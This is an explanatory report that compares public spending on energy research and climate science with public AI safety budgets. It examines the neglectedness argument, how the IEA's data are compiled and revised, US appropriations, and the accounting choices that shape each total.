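# Government energy and climate research budgets compared with public AI safety budgets

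## What is being compared, and why do the budgets matter?

Governments fund research on both climate change and the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), but they spend far less on AI safety. Energy technology is the largest item in the climate budgets, at about $55 billion of public money a year, and climate science receives some billions more. For AI safety, a small group of governments run institutes that test advanced AI models, and some also fund research on making such models behave as people intend. These AI budgets are also much harder to add up. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, has collected its members' energy research figures since the 1970s, but there is no comparable series for AI safety.

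Much of the interest in this gap comes from the argument that an extra dollar should do more good in AI safety because climate change already receives far more money. This argument requires a theory of how progress depends on spending, since budgets alone don't show what an extra dollar would achieve.

### Who makes the argument

The most explicit version of the comparison comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact. A chart in its guide *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* compares roughly $100 billion a year for climate change with roughly $1 billion for AI alignment and control. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder, wrote the guide and published another version as *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*.

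Todd describes the chart's figures as order-of-magnitude estimates. They cover only government and grant money, which leaves out more than $1 trillion of other climate finance. The AI figure of $1 billion is an upper estimate, and it looks high. The same guide cites a count of about 1,100 full-time AI safety researchers worldwide, which would mean about $900,000 for each, although many work at companies whose spending the chart is not supposed to include.

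In another note, Todd argues that if AI risk and global health were problems of similar size, and AI risk had 1% of the resources, additional work on AI would be about 100 times as effective. His example is global health, but the climate and AI figures in the chart have the same ratio. He also thinks AI risk is harder to make progress on but larger in scale, and keeps 100 as a rough overall estimate. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) moved climate change out of the organisation's top category. It stresses that the rankings apply "on the margin", meaning to the next person or dollar, given what everyone else already does, so a low rank is compatible with thinking that the world should spend a great deal on climate change.

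Two philosophers are often cited alongside 80,000 Hours in this debate, but both made weaker claims. Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival, told a seminar that people spend less on securing humanity's long-term potential than on ice cream, according to *Risky Business*, from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). His comparison covers all existential risks together, meaning risks of extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's future, so it does not compare AI with climate.

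William MacAskill, another co-founder of 80,000 Hours, discussed climate change around 2019 in *Anon asks: “Do you think climate change is neglected within EA?”* ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). He called climate change a huge problem. He guessed that the standard advice to fund AI, biosecurity and similar causes was "probably approximately right" for donors whose main concern is the long-term future. He thought neglectedness worked very differently for people choosing a career, and he left the answer open for them. He gave no figures.

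### How a budget becomes a measure of impact

The theory behind the argument is a framework that Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly named Open Philanthropy, created and 80,000 Hours developed. It ranks problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses the words scale and solvability for the first two. Importance is the good that would come from solving the problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness reflects how few resources the problem already has. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* writes the three as ratios, which multiply as follows:

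good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Multiplying the ratios cancels the middle units and leaves good done per extra dollar. The last ratio is the proportional increase in a field's resources from one extra dollar. If the field already has R dollars, that increase is 1/R, so a field with a hundredth of the money gets a hundred times the proportional increase.

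Nobody can dispute that part. The assumption that carries the weight sits in the middle ratio: a 10% increase has to buy about as much progress in a large field as in a small one. Progress that grows with the logarithm of resources has exactly this property. Write it as

progress = k × ln(R)

where k stands for how tractable the field is. The slope of this curve, the progress from one more unit of money, is k/R. Multiply by the importance of the problem, V, and the value of one more unit is V × k/R. With V and k equal across two fields, only 1/R is left to separate them.

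If two fields differ only in their budgets, one of 10 and the other of 1,000, one more unit of funding increases the smaller budget by 10% and the larger by 0.1%. On the logarithmic curve, the gains are 0.095k and 0.001k, so the gain is about 95 times as large in the smaller field. This ratio approaches 100 as the addition shrinks.

The small field's advantage shrinks as money moves into it. If 90 units move from the large field to the small one, the small field gains 2.30k and the large field loses 0.09k, a ratio of about 24. The budgets are then 100 and 910, and the next unit is worth only about nine times as much in the small field. The starting advantage also vanishes if k in the small field is a hundredth of k in the large one. A funding ratio of 100 therefore shows how much less tractable or important AI safety would have to be for the argument to fail, but not how tractable or important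 it actually is.

In *Areas of endeavour*, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt derived logarithmic returns from a simple model of a research field. The field contains many separate problems whose difficulties are spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude, and hard problems are on average worth no more than easy ones. Researchers start with the easy ones. About as many problems take between 10 and 100 units of resources as take between 100 and 1,000. Both groups bring similar benefits, but the second requires ten times the resources. Each doubling of total resources therefore brings roughly the same gain.

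Researchers do not know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also tried a version in which they work on everything in parallel. He used 100 problems of equal value, each 5% harder than the one before. The marginal return after 1,000 units was about a quarter of the marginal return after 200, close to the fifth that strictly logarithmic returns would give. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) cited real-world evidence from drug approvals, historical research progress and experience curves, which track how a product's cost falls as total output grows. He treats the law as an approximation that can fail near the beginning or end of a field. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that diminishing returns alone do not guarantee an advantage for neglected causes.

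### What goes into R

Even for someone who accepts the formula, the answer depends heavily on which spending they count. The chart's figures of $100 billion for climate and $1 billion for AI give a ratio of 100. Using the same guide's figure of $1.6 trillion for all climate finance raises the ratio to 1,600.

The estimates have also changed over time. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, an earlier 80,000 Hours profile, put spending on the worst AI risks at around $50 million in 2020. The later figure of $1 billion is twenty times that. Some of the rise must be growth and some a looser definition, but in the formula, a twentyfold rise in R cuts the value of the next dollar by a factor of twenty. For climate, the organisation's original 2016 profile started from $100 billion to $1,000 billion a year and marked this down to an "effective" $10 billion to $100 billion. *Updated Climate Change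 Problem Profile*, a critique posted in 2019, quotes the reasons, which were that much of the money would have been spent anyway, was not aimed at extreme climate risks, or was used poorly. These adjustments are sensible, but they reduce one side of the comparison by a factor of ten on the basis of judgement.

80,000 Hours warns that a narrowly defined problem tends to look more pressing than a broad one. "Combating malaria" looks more pressing than "global health" partly because someone has already picked out a promising part of the broader problem. Comparing "AI alignment and control" with "climate change" raises the same issue, since the first is a research agenda and the second takes in much of the world's energy system. The treatment of indirect effort also affects the comparison. The framework normally counts only money that people consciously direct at the problem, and useful work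 done for other reasons is reflected in the tractability score instead. Anyone who counts indirect effort for climate but not for AI will overstate the funding gap.

### From basic research to deployment

Much of the confusion comes from mixing stages of work that cost very different amounts. Statisticians usually separate basic research, applied research and development. Energy agencies add demonstration, and everything after that is deployment.

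| Stage | What people do | Solar power | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Seek knowledge with no particular use in view | Study how light frees electrons in a crystal | Study why a trained network behaves well on some unfamiliar inputs and badly on others |
| Applied research | Seek knowledge for a practical purpose | Test new materials that might turn more sunlight into electricity | Look inside a model for signals that reveal when it is lying |
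| Development | Turn findings into a working product or process | Engineer a laboratory cell into a panel that lasts decades outdoors | Engineer a lie detector that runs cheaply and reliably on a commercial model |
| Demonstration | Build a first full-scale or near-full-scale version to show that it works | Build the first commercial-size plant of a new design | No close match; the nearest is a trial of a new safeguard on a leading company's largest model |
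| Deployment | Install proven technology widely | Put standard panels on roofs and fields | Run the safeguard on every conversation in a product |

Public energy research spending means government money for research, development and demonstration (RD&D), as the IEA tracks it. It excludes deployment, which means installing technologies that already exist. Most of total climate finance goes to deployment, as Adam Jermyn pointed out in a forum comment on a $640 billion estimate of climate spending.

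The demonstration stage makes energy research budgets hard to compare with AI safety budgets. It is the most capital-intensive part of energy research because it requires construction and equipment such as turbines. An AI safeguard requires no such construction. Testing one at full scale requires access to a very large model, but companies own those models and pay most of the cost of building them. An energy budget can therefore be many times larger than an AI safety budget without employing proportionally more researchers.

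### Two counts of AI safety money

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether from accidents, deliberate misuse or loss of human control. Alignment research is the part of the field that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Todd's guide pairs alignment with control, which means safeguards that prevent disaster even if a system is misaligned.

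An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, whatever its official name. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI). The work of these institutes doesn't fit well into the stages of research. Testing whether a company's new model can help with a cyberattack is closer to inspection than to research, but designing a test that gives trustworthy results is clearly research. Few budgets list spending on these two kinds of work separately.

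Public AI safety spending therefore needs two totals. The narrow total covers only alignment research, including control work that a programme funds under the same heading. The broad total adds the institutes, AI security (protecting AI systems from attack and preventing their misuse) and trustworthy-AI programmes, which fund work on qualities such as reliability, fairness and explainability. A project on bias in a hiring algorithm can be included in the broad total but not the narrow one. Todd's $1 billion figure is closest in subject to the narrow total, but it cannot be used for either because it combines private grants with public money.

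### Reading a budget figure

Governments often announce a programme's total funding rather than its annual budget. A $500 million programme that runs for five years averages $100 million a year, so comparing its total with another field's annual budget makes it look five times too large. The same mistake is easy to make with climate funding. 80,000 Hours, for example, states that US government climate grants run to tens of billions of dollars, citing $27 billion that the Environmental Protection Agency awarded from its Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund and up to $7 billion that the Department of Energy allocated to regional hydrogen hubs. Both sums are multi-year commitments. If the agencies paid them out evenly over ten years, together they would come to at most $3.4 billion a year.

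Another problem is that planned spending often differs from actual spending, as the words "up to" and "allocated" suggest. A minister announces a sum, a legislature approves some of it, an agency signs contracts for part of that, and the treasury pays as the work gets done. For a demonstration plant, payment can come years after the announcement, and a later government may cancel the project in between. New programmes are announced long before they have accounts, so figures for a young field like AI safety tend to reflect planned spending.

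Inflation matters most for comparisons over time. A nominal figure is in the prices of the year the money was spent, and a real figure adjusts for the change in prices since then. With inflation at 3% a year, a budget frozen at $100 million buys only as much research after ten years as about $74 million did in the first year. Energy research has half a century of records, so its funding can reach a new high in nominal terms without reaching one in real terms. Most AI safety programmes are only a few years old, so mistaking a multi-year commitment for an annual budget distorts comparisons far more than ignoring inflation does.

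## How much do governments spend on energy research, and on what?

The IEA, in *The State of Energy Innovation 2026*, estimates that governments spent about $55 billion on energy research, development and demonstration in 2025. This was 2% less than in 2024, although the IEA rounds both totals to $55 billion. Spending had grown for seven years in a row, by an average of 10% a year, to a peak in 2023, before falling in 2024. Those seven years of growth nearly doubled spending, but the net rise from 2015 to 2024 was 70% after inflation because spending also fell at the start and end of that period.

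The IEA estimates that 78% of the 2024 money, about $43 billion, went to low-emissions technologies. The category covers energy efficiency, renewables, nuclear power, carbon capture, electricity grids, storage, electric vehicles, the electrification of industry, and hydrogen. The IEA also counts spending as low-emissions when it has no details or when the spending cuts across several technologies, so the true share is probably a little below 78%.

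### How the IEA arrives at the number

Each December the IEA sends its member countries a questionnaire about their energy research budgets, which they must answer as a condition of membership (IEA, 2025). Brazil also takes part, though it isn't a member. The IEA's reporting guide aligns the definition of research with the Frascati Manual, the standard for research statistics published by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The answers go into the IEA's database, *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets* (2026), which starts in 1974 and now divides the budgets into 292 technology classes.

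The database consists mostly of grants. Governments also support new energy technology with cheap loans, loan guarantees, equity stakes, tax breaks and promises to buy the output. These add up to billions of dollars a year, but data on them are scarce and the IEA leaves them out of its research total. The IEA tracks companies' own research spending separately and puts it at about $160 billion in 2024.

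The members do not all report the same thing. Germany reports money it has paid out, Denmark reports commitments to projects, and Estonia reports its initial budget. France omits state-owned companies because of its rules on business secrecy. Brazil counts some research that regulations oblige private companies to fund as government spending. Australia's submission leaves out its renewable energy agency, and Greece last sent figures for 2011. Such details can change a national total substantially. Portugal's total tripled in 2013, when the country began to include salaries and EU money. In 2021, better data from France's national research centre raised the French research total for 2002 to 2019 by an average of 21%.

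Demonstration spending makes it particularly hard to compare energy with a field that builds no plants. The database has separate columns for it, but Germany, Denmark and Finland report their demonstration spending under research and development, and the EU does the same with large prototype projects in its main research programme. Subtracting the demonstration columns from the total would therefore not remove all demonstration spending.

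A much bigger problem is that the United States has sent no data for any year after 2015. The IEA estimates American spending from public sources and uses some of those estimates in its aggregates, but it has withdrawn the national series from the database. China is not a member, and the IEA compiles China's budget from Chinese statistical yearbooks and the annual reports of state-owned enterprises. Money from these enterprises makes up a significant share of the Chinese total, and the IEA warns that it may have counted some of this money twice, as both government and corporate research.

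### Who spends the $55 billion

*IEA highlights steady growth in global public investment in clean energy innovation*, an article on the trade site GreentechLead, gives a much smaller figure for the same year. Using the database's last release of 2025, it reports public energy research budgets of $26.8 billion for 2024, up 1% on the year before. This is consistent with the $26.5 billion for 2023 that Modern Power Systems reported from an earlier release. Both figures cover only the IEA's member countries. The IEA's *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets Data Explorer* (2023) also shows a gap for 2022, with members at $24.6 billion and the world at $43.6 billion.

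Two things fill the gap. The EU has a research budget of its own, on top of those of its member states, and the IEA lists it as a separate entry outside the membership total. The rest comes from countries that don't belong to the IEA, above all China. The country table in *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* allows a rough division of the 2024 total:

| Source of the money, 2024 | Rough amount | Basis |
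|---|---|---|
| National budgets of European members | $13 billion | Country submissions, with the latest earlier figure where 2024 is missing |
| EU budget | $5 billion | EU submission |
| Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia, Mexico and New Zealand | $5 billion | Country submissions, New Zealand's from 2023 |
| United States | $9 billion | Remainder of the members' $26.8 billion |
| China and all other non-members | $23 billion | Remainder of the global $55 billion |

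The last two amounts were calculated by subtraction, so they include any errors in the others. The breakdown is still accurate enough to show that the two totals are compatible. It also shows that much of the global total depends on estimates, because China and the United States probably account for 40% to 50% of it and neither reports to the IEA.

China's public spending on energy research is uncertain. The IEA describes it as on a par with Europe's, which was $19 billion in 2024 including the EU budget. But the IEA also puts it at around 0.07% of gross domestic product (GDP), which would be only $13 billion on a GDP of roughly $19 trillion. The higher figure seems more plausible, because the lower one would leave about $10 billion for India, Brazil, South Africa and the remaining non-members, and Brazil reported only $1.1 billion for 2023. In its May 2026 launch presentation for *World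 Energy Investment 2026*, the IEA ranked China first for public energy research funding, ahead of the United States and the EU.

Europe spends the most of the four as a share of GDP, at 0.08%. More than half of that goes to efficiency and nuclear technologies. Spain, France and Belgium each spend more than 0.1% of GDP once their share of the EU budget is included. Japan spent $2.7 billion in 2024, or 0.03% of GDP, with nuclear power as its largest item, followed by efficiency and fossil fuels. US spending, at roughly $9 billion, is also about 0.03% of GDP. Energy gets about 5% of all public research money in both the United States and Europe.

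### How a revision added $6 billion

The 2025 edition of the IEA's review put the EU budget's contribution to energy research in 2023 at $2.9 billion. The 2026 edition raised the figure for the same year to $9.2 billion because the European Commission had sent in revised data with a wider scope.

The new figure includes all of the EU's contribution to ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France. It also adds the Clean Hydrogen Partnership, a joint programme with industry that receives between $50 million and $230 million of EU money a year. The largest addition appears to be the Innovation Fund, which pays for first-of-a-kind plants. The Commission had left out awards whose final budgets it had not approved, and has now assigned them to the earlier years. The IEA also cites $9 billion in Innovation Fund awards for 2023. That is more than the entire increase, so the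 exact split between the three additions is unclear.

Some of the added money is research spending only in a loose sense. It includes awards to factories for early commercial products, and payments that the European Hydrogen Bank will make for future hydrogen production. The IEA counts both as public research spending, though it notes that they differ from the grants for experiments and development that make up most of its data. The EU records the full value of an Innovation Fund grant in the year it published the call for proposals, so one year's total can include money that a plant will receive over many years.

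According to the IEA's notes to the database, the EU figures include the extra programmes only from 2021, so the series jumps that year. If the 2023 world total was around $57 billion, removing the added $6.3 billion would lower average growth over the previous seven years from 10% a year to about 8%. Part of that difference is real growth, because the Innovation Fund was new money, but Europe was paying for ITER long before 2021.

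The fall since 2023 is even less certain than the rise. The EU entry dropped by $3.9 billion in 2024, while the members' national budgets grew by 1%. The notes describe the EU's 2024 and 2025 figures as incomplete because they omit the Innovation Fund and parts of the main research programme. The IEA expects to revise them and says late Innovation Fund awards may raise the figures for both years. A later edition could easily show that spending was flat in 2024.

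The correction, which came from a change in what one funder counts, moved the energy total by more than six times the $1 billion that Todd's chart gives for all of AI alignment and control.

### Which technologies get the money

The IEA breaks spending down by technology for its members but not for the whole $55 billion. In 2024 energy efficiency received almost 30% of members' spending, more than any other area, and nuclear power received 20%. *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* charts the other technologies without giving numbers. The IEA's data explorer has the main shares for 2022, and GreentechLead reported those for 2023.

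| Technology | Earlier share | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency | 7% (1990), 22% (2010) | 24% | 24% |
| Nuclear, fission and fusion | 75% (1974) | 20% | 21% |
| Renewables | 7% (1990), 22% (2010) | 13% | 14% |
| Hydrogen and fuel cells | 3% (2012 to 2018) | 13% | 9% |
| Fossil fuels | 15% (2013) | 6% | 5% |
| Everything else, including grids and storage | – | 24% | 27% |

The fall in nuclear's share is by far the largest change. Nuclear received three-quarters of the money in 1974 and about 60% over the next decade, and its share has only recently stopped shrinking. Renewables' share rose until about 2010 and then fell. That trend is a poor guide to how much solar and wind power the world was building, because these budgets exclude deployment money, which grew enormously over the same years.

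Grids now receive more than in any earlier period. The last row of the table combines them with storage, cross-cutting research and money that governments did not allocate to any technology, so the share for grids alone must be well below 27%.

Some of these categories cover more than their names suggest. "Energy efficiency" includes batteries for electric cars as well as insulation and better boilers. "Fossil fuels" includes carbon capture, which the IEA counts as low-emissions when it calculates the 78%. In late 2025 the IEA adopted a new classification that gives carbon capture its own category and adds another for critical minerals such as lithium and cobalt. The new classification will reduce the fossil share even if government budgets stay the same, but it will hardly change the nuclear share.

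Fossil fuels receive only 5% or 6% of IEA members' energy research budgets, but 22% of world spending falls outside the low-emissions group, mostly because of spending outside the membership. In 2022, the world spent $8.1 billion on energy research that was not classed as low-carbon. Fossil fuel research by IEA members came to only about $1.5 billion. The remaining $6.6 billion or so equals roughly a third of everything that non-members and the EU budget spent on energy research that year. That fraction is approximate because the classifications do not match perfectly, but members' budgets do not represent the global mix.

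### Half a century of budgets

The IEA's records begin just after the first oil shock of 1973, when Arab producers cut supplies and prices soared. Importing countries wanted energy that no foreign government could cut off, and they spent heavily on nuclear power research. By 1980, after a second shock, IEA members were spending 0.1% of their GDP on energy research. The IEA credits this research with driving the expansion of nuclear power and making many countries less dependent on imported fuel.

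The share then fell and has never returned to its 1980 level. It is now rising but remains slightly under 0.05% of GDP, about half what it was in 1980. Members' spending has still passed its 1980 peak in real terms, because their economies have more than doubled since then. The real total is the better guide to how much research the money can buy, while the share of GDP is more useful for judging how much priority governments give to energy.

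Spending has also swung over shorter periods. American spending jumped in 2009, when Congress included energy research in its stimulus package after the financial crisis, and dropped the next year. IEA members' combined budgets fell every year from 2012 to 2016, according to ITIF's *Public Energy RD&D Budgets for IEA Members Increased in 2021* (2022), a commentary by a technology policy think tank. Budgets then began to recover, and efficiency and nuclear research contributed most to the recovery up to 2021.

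The IEA wants governments to return to spending 0.1% of GDP on energy research, which would roughly double its members' current spending. It also cites evaluations of several long-running American programmes that found benefits of at least three times the cost.

### The American cuts

The US federal budget for energy research shrank by 8% in 2025, from about $9 billion. That cut of some $700 million equals perhaps two-thirds of the fall in the world total that year. Actual spending may have dropped further, since the government also paused or cancelled some of the budgeted money while it reviewed its research priorities.

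For fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, the Trump administration requested much deeper cuts. Congress rejected most of them in an act that became law on January 23, 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) set out the figures by office of the Department of Energy, which funds most of this research:

| Office | 2025 | Requested for 2026 | Enacted for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Energy | $1,685 million | $1,210 million | $1,785 million |
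| Fossil Energy | $865 million | $595 million | $720 million |
| ARPA-E (high-risk early research) | $460 million | $200 million | $350 million |
| Electricity | $280 million | $193 million | $235 million |
| Grid Deployment | $60 million | $15 million | $25 million |
| Clean Energy Demonstrations | $50 million | $0 | $0 |
| Office of Science | $8,240 million | $7,092 million | $8,400 million |

Excluding the Office of Science, the request would have cut these offices' combined budget by 35%, but Congress cut it by 8%. The enacted sums for nuclear, fossil energy and science include money left over from earlier years, so Congress provided somewhat less new money than the table shows.

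The office for energy efficiency and renewables has a separate budget of $3.1 billion, according to *A Brief Guide to FY2026 Appropriations* by BCSE, a clean energy business group. The Federation of American Scientists found in *One Year into the Trump Administration* that the office's funding for solar research fell 31% and for wind 27%. Hydrogen funding fell only 6%, although both chambers of Congress had proposed deep cuts. Funding rose 27% for geothermal energy and 10% for water power.

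Funding for demonstration projects has shifted most sharply. The Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations, which had overseen billions of dollars from the 2021 infrastructure law, received nothing for 2026, and most of its staff had already left in 2025 under a resignation scheme, as E&E News reported in *What the spending ‘minibus’ means for DOE, Energy Star*. At the same time, Congress moved $3.1 billion from other parts of the department to advanced nuclear reactor demonstrations, according to Nuclear News in *Congress passes new nuclear funding* (2026). This sum is separate from the $3.1 billion renewables budget. Some of it had been meant for carbon capture projects and hubs that would remove carbon dioxide from the air, according to *Congress Cuts Dept of Energy Dollars, Shifts IIJA Funding* by the advocacy group Taxpayers for Common Sense, which objected to both uses of the money.

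The transfer equals about a third of a year's US energy research spending, so it could make the next US totals hard to interpret. If the IEA records the full amount in 2026, the way the EU records its Innovation Fund grants, reported US spending could reach a record that year even while most of the country's research offices were shrinking.

The Office of Science poses a larger problem of definition. According to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, its $8.4 billion pays for basic research in physics, biology, chemistry and other sciences. Some of this, such as the work on fusion, is plainly energy research, and some has nothing to do with energy. The office's budget is nearly as large as the entire US total implied by the IEA's data, so that total can include only part of it. Counting the whole budget would give a much higher US figure than the IEA's, and the difference would be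 far larger than the cuts of 2025 and 2026.

### Why governments pay for it

People who work in the field cite energy security more often than climate as a driver of energy innovation. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the IEA asked more than 270 researchers, officials, investors and company staff in over 40 countries what had driven energy innovation in 2025, apart from profit. Energy security was among the top three drivers for 80% of them, while just over half included reducing greenhouse gas emissions.

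The IEA also weighted the answers, giving three points to a first choice, two to a second and one to a third. Energy security received almost 30% of the points, lower costs for equipment and energy 23%, and emissions 17%. Respondents who work on carbon capture and hydrogen ranked emissions highest, which is unsurprising because neither technology has much of a market without climate policy.

This is weak evidence about governments' motives. The respondents were describing the field as a whole, not any particular budget, and about a third of them belonged to research networks that the IEA runs. The IEA had not asked the question before, so there is no earlier result to compare. But the answer is consistent with past spending, which was highest relative to GDP after an oil crisis, well before climate change was a major political issue. It is also consistent with the American budget for 2026,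 which favours nuclear and geothermal power over wind and solar, although all four emit very little.

The neglectedness framework normally counts only deliberate spending on a problem, so a government's motive matters. A government that funds reactor research to import less gas is spending on energy security, and the lower emissions are a by-product. By that rule, a good part of the $43 billion for low-emissions technologies should not count as climate spending. The IEA's data don't show how large that part is, because governments report which technology they funded but not why.

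## How much do governments spend on climate science and Earth observation?

Climate science funding is public money for observing, modelling and explaining the climate. Almost none of it appears in the $55 billion, because the IEA tracks only energy technology. The categories in the IEA's *RDD Documentation* range from technologies that make energy use more efficient to those that change how energy is supplied, so they include better batteries but not satellites that measure sea level.

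The United States spends about $4 billion a year on climate science by a strict count, or about $8 billion including weather satellites and forecasting. The world total on the wider count is almost certainly above $10 billion, though how far above is unknown.

### Why there is no world total

Climate science has no equivalent of the IEA's annual questionnaire, so anyone who wants a total has to assemble it from agency budgets or grant databases.

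Research councils' project databases contain many errors and gaps. Sovacool, Daniels and AbdulRafiu (2022), in *Science for whom?*, searched the records of 154 research councils in 17 countries and the European Commission for climate and energy projects funded between 1990 and 2020. They found 114,201 candidates, and had 45,200 left after removing duplicates, unfunded projects and projects with too little information. They emailed the lead researchers of all 45,200, and lost another 20,330 projects because the contact details were out of date or the researcher had died. From the rest they picked 1,500 at random and got completed questionnaires for about 1,000. Some of the researchers they reached could not remember what they had spent the money on. The work took 13 months.

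American grants are spread over as many as a hundred institutions, and many Chinese, Russian and Brazilian records are not available in English. The final sample of 1,000 projects had a combined budget of $2.3 billion. Sovacool and colleagues call the sample illustrative, so it can't be scaled up to a world total.

Published totals also need checking, so national budgets are a safer starting point. The same paper puts the councils' funding for climate and energy topics at about $1.5 trillion, and cites an earlier study that Sovacool co-wrote. That study's data covered $1.3 trillion of research on all subjects, and climate research made up less than 5% of it.

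### What the United States spends

Congress created the US Global Change Research Program in 1990 to coordinate federal agencies' research on the climate and other large-scale environmental changes. Fifteen agencies now take part. The programme has no research budget of its own. Each agency gets its money directly from Congress and reports how much of it went to global change research, and the programme adds up these amounts.

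The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025), a report by the body that does research for Congress, gives these totals in 2023 prices:

| Agency ($ million) | 1990 | 2010 | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA (space agency) | 763 | 1,350 | 1,597 | 1,774 |
| National Science Foundation | 86 | 384 | 267 | 836 |
| Department of Commerce, mainly NOAA | 28 | 434 | 333 | 588 |
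| Department of Energy | 78 | 205 | 278 | 380 |
| All others | 73 | 295 | 202 | 669 |
| Total | 1,028 | 2,668 | 2,677 | 4,247 |

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs the country's weather service and weather satellites. The Department of Energy's share, which comes from its Office of Science, supports climate modelling and a network of stations that measure clouds and radiation.

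Spending has quadrupled since 1990 after adjusting for inflation, though some of the recent growth seems to come from changes in what agencies count. The total rose by almost $1 billion between 2020 and 2021. Over that period, the National Science Foundation's reported contribution rose from $267 million to $709 million, and the Department of the Interior's rose from $41 million to $222 million. Agencies decide for themselves what to report, and these two seem more likely to have widened their definitions than to have multiplied their climate research in a year.

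The total is also incomplete because the Department of Defense has not reported lately and, according to the Congressional Research Service, the figures leave out the cost of observing networks such as satellite systems. NASA's figure can't exclude all satellite costs, though, because its $1,774 million is 82% of what it spent on Earth science in 2023, and building and flying satellites must take up much more than the remaining 18%. The omission probably applies mostly to NOAA's weather satellites.

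NASA's Earth science budget has been stable, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It rose from $1,997 million in 2021 to $2,153 million in 2026, with a high of $2,195 million in between, but declined slightly after adjusting for inflation.

### Europe, Britain and Asia

The EU's largest contribution is Copernicus, its Earth observation programme. The 2021 regulation establishing the EU's current space programme allocated Copernicus about €5.4 billion over seven years, or about €775 million a year. Members of the European Space Agency separately pay for part of the satellite development.

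Spending by Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, is harder to use here because the EU's definition of climate objectives includes clean energy and transport technology, much of which the IEA already counts as energy research. The programme has about €95 billion for the same seven years, and under its founding regulation at least 35% of this is expected to serve climate objectives. That would be nearly €5 billion a year, more than the whole American total above, but the part that pays for climate science must be far smaller, and the headline figures don't show it separately.

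Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) plans to give the Met Office, the national weather and climate service, £327 million in 2026/27, more than five times the £60 million planned for AISI. Britain also expects to pay £2,121 million that year towards EU programmes including Horizon Europe and Copernicus. DSIT does not split that sum between them, and most Horizon Europe research is unrelated to climate. The UK Space Agency's £679 million likewise covers many kinds of space activity besides Earth observation.

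Adding these budgets together still leaves out Japan, China and the national weather services of the EU's member states. Japan and China both operate weather satellites and run major climate models, and Japan has flown satellites dedicated to measuring greenhouse gases since 2009.

### Satellites, computers and researchers

Climate science budgets pay for three quite different things:

| Use of the money | What it buys | Examples |
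|---|---|---|
| Satellites and observing networks | Spacecraft, ground stations, ships, aircraft and buoys | NOAA's satellite service, $1,666 million; its ships and aircraft, $461 million |
| Supercomputers and models | Computing time, and the people who write and maintain the models | A Met Office supercomputer payment of about £124 million; part of the Energy Department's $380 million |
| Analysis by researchers | Salaries and grants for people who interpret the data | Part of the NOAA research office's $634 million; much of the National Science Foundation's $836 million |

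The NOAA amounts are for fiscal year 2026 and come from *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026), an American Geophysical Union article. NOAA's satellites cost 2.6 times as much as its research office, and its satellites, ships and aircraft together cost 3.4 times as much. Even the higher ratio understates how much more NOAA spends on hardware than on research, because the research office runs its own laboratories and measuring stations.

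A single satellite programme can cost more than all of that research. In May 2026 a House of Representatives committee proposed $677 million in 2027 for GeoXO, the next generation of satellites NOAA is developing to watch the Western Hemisphere from a fixed position, and $620 million for the entire research office. The first satellite won't launch until 2032.

Part of the reason is that a climate record is only useful if it continues for decades, but satellites wear out. Ideally, a replacement flies alongside the old satellite for a time so that scientists can compare their measurements. Agencies have to order replacements many years ahead and pay for them whether or not there is money left for people to study the data. The Biden administration's 2025 request would have raised NOAA's satellite spending by nearly 20%, to $2.1 billion, or about a third of the agency's budget, according to the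 American Institute of Physics.

Supercomputers make budgets lumpy in a similar way. The Met Office's planned funding runs as follows:

| Year | Planned funding |
|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £310 million |
| 2026/27 | £327 million |
| 2027/28 | £456 million |
| 2028/29 | £337 million |
| 2029/30 | £347 million |

DSIT attributes the temporary rise in the Met Office's budget in 2027/28 to a contracted payment for its second-generation supercomputer. The budgets for the years on either side average £332 million, so the payment adds about £124 million, or 27% of the 2027/28 total. It would hardly change the number of climate scientists at work, and treating 2027/28 as a typical year would overstate the Met Office's normal budget by more than a third.

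Satellites and supercomputers swell these totals much as demonstration plants swell energy budgets.

### Costs that weather and climate share

Most of this hardware has several users. Forecasters use satellite measurements of air temperature to predict tomorrow's storms, and the same measurements become part of the climate record once scientists have collected them for long enough. The Met Office uses its computers for both daily forecasts and climate projections for the next century. Only one of Copernicus's six services covers climate change. The others cover the atmosphere, the oceans, land, emergencies and security.

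There is no correct way to split a shared cost, so the total depends on a choice. A climate-only count takes what agencies themselves label as climate research. A full count takes the whole budget of every service that climate science depends on. For the United States they come out like this:

| $ billion | Climate-only count | Full count |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| NOAA | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| National Science Foundation | 0.8 | 0.8 |
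| Department of Energy | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Other agencies | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Total | 4.2 | 8.3 |

The climate-only column shows the Global Change Research Program's total for 2023. The full count replaces two entries in that total with 2026 budgets, one for all of NASA's Earth science and one for NOAA's satellites, research office, weather service, ships and aircraft. Including the rest of NOAA, which also manages fisheries and coasts, would raise the full count to about $10.2 billion.

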